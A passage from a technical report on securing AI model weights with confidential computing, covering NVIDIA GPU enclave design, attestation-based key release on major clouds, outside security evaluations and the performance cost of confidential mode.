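| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees keys with the driver | 6 |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Sets up protected memory, checks signed commands, wipes memory | 6 |
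| Copy engines | Move data in and out, decrypting and encrypting it | 32 |

Gu and colleagues worked out much of this division of labour from NVIDIA's patents and driver code, because NVIDIA has published few details.

### Starting an H100 in confidential mode

The driver that controls the GPU runs inside the confidential virtual machine. Startup goes roughly as follows.

1. An administrator switches on confidential mode. The setting is stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU and takes effect at the next reset.
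2. The FSP's permanent boot code checks the signature on the FSP's own firmware. On boards with an additional security chip, that chip checks it too.
3. The driver places the GSP's firmware in ordinary shared memory, where the host could alter it. The FSP copies the first part into the GPU and verifies NVIDIA's signature before letting it run. That part then loads and verifies the rest.
4. The GPU sets aside most of its memory as the *compute protected region* and turns on a firewall that blocks the host from it.
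5. The driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the session keys.
6. The owner's software checks an attestation report from the GPU. If the report passes, the software marks the GPU as ready, and programs can run on it.

The firewall in step 4 also covers the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that determine how the chip behaves. The host normally reads and changes these through a 16 MB window of addresses. To see how much confidential mode hides, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole window four bytes at a time, for a total of 4,194,304 reads. With confidential mode off, about 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 did. They couldn't find out what all of the 1,042 were for, and asked NVIDIA to explain why they need to stay visible.

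NVIDIA also closed some less obvious routes. Servers usually contain a separate small computer, the baseboard management controller, that technicians use to repair a machine remotely. In confidential mode, this controller can get little more than anonymous health information from the GPU. The GPU also disables its debugging port, as well as its performance counters, which record the chip's activity in enough detail that they could reveal something about its work. A developer mode leaves the counters on, so an owner should make sure a production GPU isn't using it.

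The key agreement in step 5 follows an industry standard called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). It includes a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which each side sends the other a public value and combines the one it receives with its own private value. Both sides arrive at the same secret, which someone who sees only the public values can't feasibly compute. The host could try to intercept the messages and run a separate exchange with each side, which is one reason the GPU also has to prove its identity.

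On an H100, the driver and the GPU derive 44 session keys from this secret. Each of the eight copy engines has four keys, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the operating system's drivers. The GPU destroys the session keys when it resets. However, Diffie–Hellman is a public-key method, so recorded PCIe traffic carries the same long-term risk as recorded TLS traffic.

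### One piece of the model on its way to the GPU

Suppose the owner has split the trillion-parameter model into pieces of 1 MiB, and the virtual machine has obtained the data key. Each piece goes through these steps:

1. The virtual machine fetches the encrypted piece, checks its tag and decrypts it with the data key. When the plaintext moves from the processor to main memory, the memory controller encrypts it under the virtual machine's own key.
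2. NVIDIA's driver software encrypts the piece again, this time using AES-GCM and a session key. It writes the ciphertext and a tag to a *bounce buffer*, a staging area in memory that the virtual machine shares with the outside.
3. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks the tag, decrypts the piece and writes it to the protected region.
4. The GPU's compute cores read the plaintext from there whenever the model runs.

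The host can read the bounce buffer at any time, but it has none of the three keys, and the tag check exposes any change it makes. Resending an old message also fails. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that both ends count the messages and use the count to set the nonce, and that the receiver relies on its own count rather than a number sent with the message. The receiver therefore checks a repeated message with a different nonce from the one used to encrypt it, and the tag doesn't match.

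When a copy engine moves data out of the protected region, it encrypts the data first. Once the compute cores have accessed protected memory, trying to access anything outside it causes a memory fault. This guards against a faulty program writing weights where the host can read them. NVIDIA adapted the idea from a much older feature of its graphics chips, which stopped people from copying decoded films out of video memory.

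### What is encrypted, and what is only out of reach

The weights are still in plaintext in GPU memory. The company Spheron, for example, describes NVIDIA's confidential mode as encrypting GPU memory with a key generated inside the GPU, and similar statements appear in some research papers. They are wrong about the hardware described here. Gu and colleagues state that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory when it processes them. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, list what confidential mode encrypts, and GPU memory isn't on the list. (They work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting, so they would have no reason to understate the protection.)

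| Where the weights are | Encrypted? | What keeps the host out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual machine's private memory | Yes | The virtual machine's memory key |
| Inside the CPU | No | Access checks in the processor |
| Bounce buffer | Yes | Session key |
| PCIe connection | Yes | Session key |
| GPU memory | No | The GPU's firewall and its packaging |
| GPU compute cores | No | The GPU's firewall and its packaging |

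The GPU does not encrypt its memory, but it is easy to think it does because the weights arrive encrypted, the memory they go to is called "protected", and the CPU does encrypt its own memory.

NVIDIA treats GPU memory differently from a server's main memory because GPU memory is much harder to reach. Main memory comes in modules that plug into the motherboard, and someone can insert a probe between a module and its socket. The GPU's memory (HBM) sits beside the processor in the same sealed package, connected by dense wiring. An attacker would have to open the package to tap it, and would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such sophisticated physical attacks.

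Verma and Drean put the boundary at the edge of the chip and say that anything leaving it has to be encrypted. HBM doesn't quite fit that rule, since the memory stacks are separate chips mounted beside the GPU. NVIDIA instead relies on the package, which holds both the GPU and the memory, as the boundary.

An attacker who gets past the GPU's firewall can read the weights in plaintext, whereas one who gets past the CPU's access checks and reads the virtual machine's memory chips directly finds only encrypted data. Because GPU memory is unencrypted, destroying a key would not make leftover data unreadable, so the GPU has to wipe its memory before the next customer uses it. SEC2 deletes the session keys and erases the memory before the host can access it again.

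Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed 51 enclave designs for GPUs and other accelerators in *SoK* (2026) and found that many, like NVIDIA's, had no memory encryption and so couldn't withstand physical attacks. They also found that encrypting accelerator memory often slowed a design significantly. Because a GPU reads its weights continuously as it generates text, encryption would slow the generation of every token.

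### From one GPU to a whole rack

The H100 in the IBM and Ohio State study has 80 GB of memory. The trillion-parameter model needs 1 TB for its weights alone, or at least 13 such GPUs, so a large model depends on an enclave that covers several GPUs and the links between them. NVIDIA calls these links NVLink, and connects them through switch chips called NVSwitches. NVIDIA's protection of this traffic has changed with each generation:

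| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs in one enclave | 1 or 8 | Up to 8 | 72 |
| Traffic between GPUs | Plaintext | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| CPU | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD | NVIDIA's own |
| Path from CPU to GPU | Bounce buffers | Bounce buffers, with direct access to follow | Encrypted direct link |

Hopper's first confidential mode covered a single GPU. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs in a server and their four switches to one confidential virtual machine. This mode encrypts traffic over PCIe but not traffic between the GPUs. According to NVIDIA's announcement, leaving that traffic unencrypted improves performance, and the attestation report covers the switches as well as the GPUs. The report must cover the switches because they handle plaintext and the weights' owner has to trust them.

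A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirmed that a physical attack could expose NVLink traffic and called the design an explicit tradeoff between performance and security. It also explained why such an attack would be difficult. NVLink is proprietary, so decoding equipment is probably hard to get. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and the probe might disturb the signals enough for someone to notice. These obstacles would deter most thieves but offer less protection against a state that can buy the same servers to practise on.

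How much of the model an eavesdropper on NVLink can see depends on the software. When several GPUs share a model, they mostly exchange partial results, and each can load its own portion of the weights over encrypted PCIe. The eavesdropper would then see the results of calculations on customers' data rather than the weights. But if the software loads weights onto one GPU and distributes them from there, or moves them between GPUs during training, the weights cross NVLink in plaintext.

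Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic with dedicated hardware that runs at close to the link's full speed. If only the GPUs hold the keys, the switches forward ciphertext and the owner no longer has to trust them with the contents. Gu and colleagues describe such a scheme, in which each pair of GPUs shares its own keys. Software support took a while to arrive. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another forum thread, a user first found that NVLink didn't appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, and later reported that eight B200s were working with full encryption under a newer driver. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists support for up to eight GPUs on its B200 and B300 servers.

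Blackwell's hardware is also meant to eliminate bounce buffers, using two further standards. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) lets a confidential virtual machine accept a device into its trust boundary, after which the device can access private memory directly. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the PCIe connection in hardware, so the CPU no longer has to encrypt each transfer in software. The CPU and the GPU must both support the standards, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. Gu and colleagues note that in early 2026 NVIDIA's drivers still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux had only just gained initial support for the new method. Verma and Drean were still waiting for that support in June.

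Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the enclave to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system is now in production. NVIDIA had already built racks around its own Grace CPU, but Grace didn't support confidential computing, so Blackwell enclaves depended on servers with Intel or AMD processors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* reports that Grace's successor, Vera, includes Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture, a counterpart to TDX and SEV-SNP.

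NVIDIA's technical description of the platform lists encryption for the direct link between CPUs and GPUs, for NVLink, and for connections to PCIe devices, but not for the GPUs' own memory, so owners should assume that the weights are in plaintext there too. Each Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory, which gives the rack about 20.7 TB, enough to hold the trillion-parameter model 20 times. With a rack-wide enclave, such a model no longer has to fit into eight GPUs to stay inside one trust boundary, but the boundary contains many more chips and much more firmware, any of which could have a flaw. So far, the evidence that the boundary is secure comes mainly from NVIDIA.

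### What IBM and Ohio State found

The most detailed outside examination is of the H100, the oldest of these products. Gu and colleagues (MLSys 2026) tested a server with AMD processors, SEV-SNP and eight H100s. Their setup didn't support confidential mode across several GPUs, so they assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine. They used two such virtual machines, with different versions of Linux and NVIDIA's driver.

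The researchers couldn't look inside the GPU, so they monitored the software and memory around it. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver and of the driver that manages memory shared between the CPU and GPU. The researchers added code to both to record which processor inside the GPU received each request and which key protected it. To monitor NVIDIA's closed-source software, they replaced OpenSSL, the cryptographic library it used, with a version that logged every call. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a malicious host could.

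Researchers have identified six paths by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the path for management commands, the driver encrypts the commands but leaves information about their queue in plaintext. The host can therefore follow their progress, and it may be able to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder them by changing the queue's position markers. It can't read the commands or write new ones.

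A second path carries small memory transfers for the driver. The researchers timed all 4,394 transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so a host that measures the timing could estimate a transfer's size. The path for reporting memory errors leaked only a counter showing that a new error had occurred, which the researchers considered low risk.

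Two other paths depend on SEC2, which can decrypt but not encrypt. One sets up the system that moves memory pages between CPU and GPU, and the other wipes GPU memory. In both, the driver signs its commands, so the host can't substitute its own. But SEC2's completion signals are unprotected, so the host could read or alter them. This is a concern for memory wiping because the weights stay in plaintext until it finishes. The researchers didn't show that anyone could recover data this way.

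None of these leaks expose the weights. They mostly reveal when the GPU is working, what kind of work it is doing and roughly how much data is involved. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team and recommended encrypting the queue information and making the timing less revealing.

The sixth path carries the weights. It belongs to CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, and the parts of CUDA that move data are closed-source. The researchers could see CUDA collect the right keys and call the encryption functions, which fits NVIDIA's account of how bounce buffers work. They couldn't follow the data from start to finish, and they marked both the confidentiality and the integrity of this path as unknown. They call their description of how it protects model weights "reasoned speculation".

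### The firmware that outsiders can't read

Much of the GPU's protection depends on code that only NVIDIA can inspect, because the security processors' firmware and the CUDA components just mentioned are largely closed. It is also partly unclear which processor does what. In a 2023 talk, NVIDIA said the FSP sets up confidential mode and produces attestation reports, but the company's patents describe SEC2 doing both. Gu and colleagues argue that this discrepancy doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the trust boundary. They also found signs in the driver that SEC2 has a larger role in startup on Blackwell, so conclusions about the H100's firmware may not apply to Blackwell.

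Closed designs are common in this field. Wang and colleagues found that source code had been released for only 12 of the 51 designs they surveyed. Open code would let an AI developer, or an expert it hires, look for flaws in the firmware before trusting the GPU with a model, though it would not guarantee that the firmware is sound. For now the owner of the weights has to rely on NVIDIA's review and on researchers who test the chip from outside. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, which blocks forged firmware, but a genuine version with a serious bug would still run.

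## How a key is released only to a verified enclave

Signed firmware can still be flawed, so before releasing the data key, the owner of the weights needs to know which firmware version the GPU is running and which software is in the confidential virtual machine. Attestation provides this information. It also fixes a weakness in the unwrap request described earlier, which let any machine with the right login get the key.

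### From boot to decrypted weights

Suppose a server with a GPU enclave needs to load the trillion-parameter model. A verifier (a program that checks attestation reports) and a key service (the software in front of the HSM) handle its request.

1. The confidential virtual machine starts. Each layer of software hashes the next layer before running it, and the CPU keeps the results, called measurements, in protected registers.
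2. Software in the enclave creates a new key pair and keeps the private key in the enclave's memory. The verifier sends it a nonce.
3. The CPU platform puts the measurements, the nonce and a hash of the public key into a report and signs it. The GPU signs a separate report on its own firmware.
4. The verifier checks both reports: the certificates behind the signatures, the nonce, the firmware versions and the measurements.
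5. The key service compares the results with the owner's policy.
6. If every condition holds, the HSM unwraps the data key. The key service encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
7. The enclave decrypts the data key with its private key, then decrypts the weights piece by piece, checking each tag.

The key exchange in this sequence follows *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

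For most boot stages, the register in step 1 holds a running hash. To record a component whose hash is $m$, the CPU computes

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Software can add to the register only in this way, so a malicious program can't erase the entry that the previous layer made for it.

On Intel's TDX, a small Intel program called the quoting enclave signs the report in step 3, because the virtual machine can't sign its own. The virtual machine produces a version that only the same physical machine can check, and the quoting enclave signs it with a key that Intel has certified.

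According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 derives its signing key from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of the firmware it has loaded. The GPU's attestation report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component or setting. To check the report, the verifier collects a chain of five certificates that ends at NVIDIA. It replaces the last certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one, and checks with NVIDIA's servers whether any certificate has been revoked. It then downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of accepted measurements for that driver and firmware. The GPU fails verification if any record isn't on the lists.

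The host carries all these messages, but it gains little from tampering with them. If it swaps in its own public key, the signature no longer matches. If it resends an old report, the nonce is wrong. It can copy the encrypted data key in step 6, but only the enclave has the private key that decrypts it. (Microsoft's version uses an RSA key here, so a recording of the exchange carries the same long-term risk as recorded TLS traffic.)

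Measurements cover software only as it loads. If a hacker later exploits a bug in the program that serves the model, the registers and the report stay the same.

### Connecting the two reports

The GPU's report covers its firmware but not the driver in the virtual machine, which sets up the encrypted session with the GPU. A malicious driver could tamper with that session without invalidating the report. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, therefore recommends checking the driver through the CPU's attestation. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends Secure Boot for the same purpose, because Secure Boot allows only drivers signed by the operating system's distributor to load.

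The verifier also has to confirm that both reports come from the same enclave. CENSUS put the hash of a server's TLS certificate into the CPU report, then requested the GPU's results over a connection secured with that certificate, so only the virtual machine described in the CPU report could have answered.

An owner can instead build the GPU check into the enclave's software, which requests the data key only if the GPU passes. The CPU's measurements cover that software, so the key service gets indirect evidence about the GPU. This works only if the policy requires that exact software, because a different program could skip the check.

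### A policy and a mismatch

The short policy below combines conditions from Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*. Confidential Space is Google's hardened operating system for enclaves, and the container is the package that holds the owner's software. The hash is shortened.

```
assertion.swname == "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE"
&& "STABLE" in assertion.submods.confidential_space.support_attributes
&& assertion.submods.container.image_digest == "sha256:837ccb60..."
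&& assertion.submods.nvidia_gpu.cc_mode == "ON"
```

The second line requires a version of the operating system that Google still supports, which also excludes debug versions. The third specifies one exact container. The fourth requires the GPU to be in confidential mode and rules out the developer mode that turns off the GPU's protections.

Suppose an engineer updates one library in the container. The hash changes, so the third condition is false and the key service refuses the request. The weights stay encrypted and the model doesn't load. This happens whether the engineer fixed a bug or added a backdoor, because the hash doesn't indicate what changed.

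The owner therefore has to add the new hash to the policy before installing the update, and should remove the old one soon afterwards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could otherwise start a retired enclave with a known flaw, obtain the key because the policy still approves that enclave, and use the flaw to steal the weights.

Mismatches can also be false alarms. Google Cloud currently lists a fault in which GPU attestation fails because record 9 doesn't match. The customer has to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again, because rebooting from inside it doesn't help. Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix. An operator under pressure to get a model back online might be tempted to drop the GPU condition, which would remove its protection on every server.

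### How three cloud providers do it

Azure, Google Cloud and AWS all offer key release based on attestation, but they check different things.

| | Azure | Google Cloud (Confidential Space) | AWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks the report | Microsoft's attestation service | Google's attestation service | AWS's key service |
| What a policy can test | Claims about the virtual machine | Operating system, container, virtual machine and GPU | Measurements of the boot software |
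| What the enclave gets | The wrapping key itself, encrypted | Permission to use the wrapping key | The data key, encrypted |
| Is the GPU's report checked too? | Not in the documented example | Partly, for a single H100 | No GPU measurement listed |

Azure departs from the usual rule that the wrapping key never leaves the HSM. The owner marks the key as exportable and attaches a policy, and the HSM releases the key to a virtual machine that satisfies the policy. According to Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*, the policy can use only claims from Microsoft's attestation service. An enclave that has received the wrapping key can unwrap every data key encrypted under it without another request to the HSM, so a separate wrapping key for each model would be prudent.

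Microsoft's example policy requires the machine to have a genuine AMD SEV-SNP processor and to be a compliant Azure confidential virtual machine. Neither condition identifies the customer's software, so an owner who copied the example would release the key to any such machine with the right Azure identity, whatever program it was running. The sample token also contains no claims about a GPU. An owner using Azure should therefore add a condition on the software and have that software check the GPU.

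Google's token does include GPU claims, but Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* cautions that the confidential-mode claim covers only the GPU's driver, not the whole device. The token also lists the GPU's identity and firmware version, which a policy can test, and Google provides a separate tool for checking the device's report. Confidential Space supports only one H100 per enclave. The trillion-parameter model needs at least 13, so its owner couldn't use this service as it stands.

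In September 2025, AWS introduced attestation for ordinary virtual machines, including those with GPUs (AWS, 2025). Customers could already configure such a machine to lock out their own administrators, but they could not prove they had done so. Now the customer builds a system image, records its measurements, and writes them into the policy that controls the key's release. The supported machines include some with Blackwell GPUs, so this method can also protect larger models.

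The signature comes from AWS's hypervisor rather than from a CPU maker. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* lists no register for GPU firmware, and the two registers for early boot code hold constant values so that AWS can update that code. The owner therefore learns which software is on the machine but has to trust AWS for the hypervisor and the hardware. AWS has tried to earn that trust through an outside review in 2023 and, this year, an isolation component that it has formally verified, meaning a mathematical proof covers its code. This arrangement is useful against thieves among the developer's own staff, but it protects less well against a dishonest cloud provider than an enclave whose evidence comes from the chip maker does.

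### Reproducible builds

A measurement that matches the owner's expected value shows that the enclave is running the software the owner expected. But if that value came from whoever built the software, the owner knows only that the software hasn't been changed, not what it does. The builder may have published clean source code and compiled something else.

A reproducible build solves this problem because anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same file, and so the same hash. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. The owner can rebuild the software or have an auditor do it.

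Ordinary builds aren't reproducible, because compilers insert timestamps, build tools download whatever library version is current, and the order of files changes. Developers have to fix each of these problems, then do the same for the container and the enclave image. Where they can't, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either using tools that compare the compiled program with its source or using a program that a trusted third party has already built and checked.

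Confidential Space's source code is open, and outsiders have validated Google's process for building it. But Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge that nobody outside the company can reproduce the individual builds, because the builds take Google's private signing keys as inputs.

### The CENSUS evaluation

In an April 2025 report, CENSUS tested how much of this an outsider could check in practice on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX processors and H100 GPUs. Its engineers took a standard Ubuntu 24.04 image, packaged the kernel and its startup settings into one file, and started it as a confidential virtual machine. They then tried to derive each measurement independently and compared the results with the signed attestation report.

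| Measurement | What it covers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MRTD | The virtual machine's first firmware | Reproduced with Google's tool, but without the source code |
| RTMR0 | Firmware configuration | Not calculated in advance; harder to predict |
| RTMR1 | The packaged kernel | Exact match |
| RTMR2 and RTMR3 | Later stages | Unused in this setup, so still zero |
| MRSEAM | Intel's TDX module | No way to rebuild it |

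CENSUS also rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source and got a hash that matched the published one. It sent the GPU's report to NVIDIA's attestation service and checked the result against a policy. Intel's combined CPU and GPU attestation didn't work on Google's machines, so CENSUS linked the two reports itself, using the TLS certificate described above.

Attestation mostly worked as designed, but CENSUS identified several weaknesses. Google had not published the source code of the virtual machine's initial firmware, so customers had to trust it or reverse-engineer it. Intel offered no way to rebuild the TDX module. The field that should identify the module's signer was empty, which Intel said was normal when Intel signs it.

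CENSUS was also concerned about how much depends on Intel. Each processor has a key that certifies its reports, and Intel can derive the private half. Intel could therefore alter a report and sign it again, and the certificates would still be valid, though CENSUS considered this unlikely. CENSUS also found a bug in Intel's attestation service during testing, and advised customers to check the service's result against the original report.

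The evaluation compared two ways of storing disk keys. An external key service can refuse a server its key at any time, but the server can't start if the network is down. A key sealed inside the virtual machine works offline, but nobody can revoke it from outside. The external service protects weights better, because an owner who discovers a flaw needs to be able to cut off every affected server.

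The team spent some of its time on practical problems. Google's web console and command line couldn't start these machines directly, so the engineers had to request them through instance groups, and each took about 20 minutes to set up. An NVIDIA driver newer than the recommended one crashed the virtual machine. The engineers also couldn't turn on Multi-Instance GPU, which divides one GPU among several customers, and never found out why.

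Some of this has changed since. Google's tokens now carry CPU and GPU claims together, and the examples in its documentation use later drivers than the one that crashed. Intel documents combined attestation as a regular feature, with an optional local verifier for the GPU's evidence. Secure Boot partly addresses the driver problem.

Confidential Space still doesn't support GPU partitioning, but this hardly affects frontier models, which need many GPUs. The firmware problem is more serious. In 2026, Trask and colleagues still described the CPU makers' lowest-level firmware as closed and impossible to rebuild. Intel can re-sign reports because of how it issues certificates, so an ordinary update wouldn't remove that ability.

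### Who the owner still has to trust

The first parties that must be trusted are the chip makers. Intel or AMD certifies the CPU's signing key, NVIDIA certifies the GPU's, and all three supply firmware that outsiders can't fully inspect. Trask and colleagues argue that this is tolerable for two reasons. The CPU firmware's security version is tied to the key that signs the report, so a machine can't claim to run a newer version than it does. And every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator can't use it to target one victim. To steal weights with a false report, a chip maker would also need someone to present the report to the key service and supply the encrypted weights. Trask and colleagues therefore see collusion between the manufacturer and the cloud provider as the main danger. Such collusion would be hard for a criminal to arrange, but perhaps easier for a state with legal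 power over both companies.

The owner must also trust the attestation service, because a key service that accepts its tokens never checks the hardware's report itself. Google's token, for example, includes the status of the TDX firmware, but Google says this shows only that the firmware was current when its rollout began and doesn't guarantee that it still matches Intel's latest version. An owner can avoid the service by checking Intel's certificates directly, though this takes more work. Local checking is only partly independent for GPUs, because NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* still relies on NVIDIA's servers for accepted measurements and revoked certificates.

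Whoever writes the key's release policy can undo all the other protections. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, warned in a review of Confidential Space that customers who use its tokens to reach resources on AWS might leave out the check for a supported image, which could let a debug version of the operating system gain access. AWS keys carry a similar risk. A key created without a policy gets a default one that gives the owner's account full access, including decryption, and AWS advises customers to restrict that access.

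An attacker may also edit a correct policy. Azure has a setting that makes a release policy immutable, which would stop even a hijacked administrator account from loosening the conditions, but it is off in Microsoft's sample. If an immutable policy names an exact software version, the owner needs a new wrapping key for every update.

### Preparing a model for the enclave

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the preparation of a model *provisioning* in their paper, which is a reference design and doesn't describe a system that Anthropic runs. After training, the owner encrypts the weights and the architecture description and uploads the ciphertext to ordinary storage. The enclave program is a generic loader that contains no secrets, so all parties can inspect its code and the same program can serve many models.

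Unencrypted copies of the weights may remain on the training machines. For the most dangerous models, the paper suggests destroying these copies immediately after provisioning, or training inside an enclave so that even the developer's staff never have access to unencrypted weights.

The owner must also decide where to run the key service:

| Location | Advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
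| The cloud provider's service | Built-in support for attestation | The provider, or anyone who takes over the owner's account, could change the policy |
| The owner's own machine | The cloud provider can't change the policy | The owner has to secure the connection and write the attestation checks correctly |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves the enclave | The enclave may have nowhere permanent to store it |

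RAND's study defines five security levels for weights, and the top two are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that at those levels the key must be created and stored inside an enclave, which in effect requires the third option. They suggest an enclave that never shuts down and keeps the key in its encrypted memory. If a power failure stopped every copy of the enclave at once, the key would be lost and the encrypted weights could no longer be decrypted.

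For particularly risky models, the paper also proposes keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. An attacker with stolen access could then use it only during those short periods, and any request at another time would stand out. This suits a model that a few servers load on a schedule, but not one that runs on a large fleet where machines restart all day.

### Risks named in the paper

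Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate risks that come with the technology from those that the builders of a particular system introduce. The first group includes flaws in the CPU's isolation, the hypervisor or the GPU's firmware. It also includes components tampered with before delivery and advances in codebreaking. An attacker who could forge the signatures on attestation reports would get the key from the key service without having to break AES. Owners can't fix these flaws themselves, but they can install patches quickly. For RAND's top level, the recommendation is to employ a team that looks for undiscovered flaws.

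The second group is longer, and more of it is within the owner's control:

| Part of the system | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Running enclave | It runs in debug mode, has unnecessary network access, or leaves the GPU's protections off |
| Enclave program | A bug in the code that reads prompts or network replies lets an attacker take control |
| Connections | The program fails to check a certificate, so the host can impersonate the key service |
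| Key service | Too many people can use the key or edit the policy, or retired enclaves keep their access |
| Encryption | One key protects too much data, or a thief keeps the ciphertext until the key leaks |
| Build system | Malware adds code to the enclave program before anyone measures it |

The build system is an especially attractive target because attestation alone can't detect tampering there. If malware alters the program during compilation, the owner will measure the altered version, enter its hash in the policy, and release the key to it on every server. Rebuilding the program on a separate, clean machine would expose the change. If the attacker has altered the source code instead, both machines will produce the same malicious program, and only someone reading the code is likely to notice.

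## What enclaves cost in serving and training speed

Attestation and key release happen once, when the enclave starts, so they don't slow the requests that follow. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that attesting the CPU and GPU together took 1.16 seconds on a server with one H200. Any lasting slowdown comes from confidential mode, which changes how the CPU and GPU communicate for as long as the model runs. Measured losses range from nothing detectable to more than half of a server's output.

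Overhead is the share of throughput a server loses when confidential mode is turned on. Throughput is the number of tokens the server produces per second for all its users together, and latency is how long one user waits. The same slowdown can look very different depending on which of the two is measured.

### Why arithmetic is nearly free

GPU memory isn't encrypted, so multiplying matrices involves no encryption or decryption. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested this on a B300 for Phala, which sells enclave hosting. A large matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. They also chained 96,000 multiplications into a single job that never involved the CPU, which took 7,038 milliseconds, compared with 7,029 normally.

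University researchers Yang, Sonji and Jog got much the same result on the older H100. In *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (ISPASS 2025), they ran a range of standard GPU programs and found that the GPU's own computations took 0.48% longer on average with confidential computing on.

Enclaves make data transfers between the CPU and the GPU much slower, because the data has to pass through the bounce buffer and the CPU encrypts it in software. On Yin and Wang's B300, the transfer rate to the GPU fell from 55.5 to 11.3 GB a second. In the ISPASS study, copies took 5.8 times as long on average. The slowdown was worst with software that lets the GPU fetch data from main memory as needed, where the GPU's computations ran 189 times slower on average.

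Encryption speed is only part of the problem. When Yin and Wang disabled the CPU's widest encryption instructions, transfers slowed by 3.4%. Each transfer also takes the same setup time regardless of its size. Software that serves language models sends many tiny messages, so it can lose a lot of time to setup while moving little data.

A model answers a request in two phases. In *prefill* it processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a large burst of arithmetic and produces the first token of the answer. In *decode* it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before. The serving software, or engine, usually handles a batch of requests together, so each decode step produces one token per request. Each decode step takes only milliseconds, and the CPU has to direct every step.

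### One decode step

The CPU directs the GPU mostly through *kernel launches*. A kernel is a function that runs on the GPU, and a launch is the command to run it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the cost of a launch on a B200 at 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12. (They work for Confidential.ai, which sells enclave services.)

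Twelve microseconds seems trivial until one counts the launches. Asad and Grunseid served Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, to eight users at once with the popular open-source engine vLLM. It produced 1,772 tokens a second normally and 1,179 in confidential mode. Each step yields eight tokens, so the time per step is

$$\frac{8}{1{,}772} \approx 4.51 \text{ ms} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{8}{1{,}179} \approx 6.79 \text{ ms}$$

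The difference is about 2.3 milliseconds. At 12 microseconds each, about 185 launches would account for nearly all of it:

$$185 \times 12\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.2 \text{ ms}$$

Asad and Grunseid inferred the figure of 185 from these speeds and report that it matches how vLLM divides a step. Their account is plausible, but a direct count would be a more independent check.

This example also shows why latency figures look worse than throughput figures. The step takes 50% longer, but throughput falls by 33%. If latency rises by a fraction $x$ and the batch stays the same, throughput falls by $x/(1+x)$, so doubling latency reduces throughput by 50%.

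The remedy for launch costs is a *CUDA graph*, a recording of a sequence of launches that the CPU can replay with a single command. To isolate the effect, Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates a decode step with about 181 launches:

| How the CPU launches the step | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One launch at a time | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 141% |
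| One graph for the whole step | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 4% |

The extra 3.7 milliseconds in the first row comes to about 20 microseconds per launch, not 12. Asad and Grunseid advise treating 12 as a minimum, and they measured about 31 microseconds per launch with eight GPUs in the enclave. Verma and Drean of Tinfoil found a similar jump on Blackwell between one GPU and two. They couldn't explain it and suggested asking NVIDIA.

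Real engines usually don't get the full benefit shown in the second row. In the Qwen example, vLLM already used graphs, but it splits them at every attention layer (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones), which leaves many launches. Turning graphs off altogether is much worse. Without them, the same model produced 246 tokens a second normally and 127 in confidential mode. In Verma and Drean's tests, running vLLM without graphs added 25 to 35 percentage points to the increase in decode latency.

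### When the CPU has to wait

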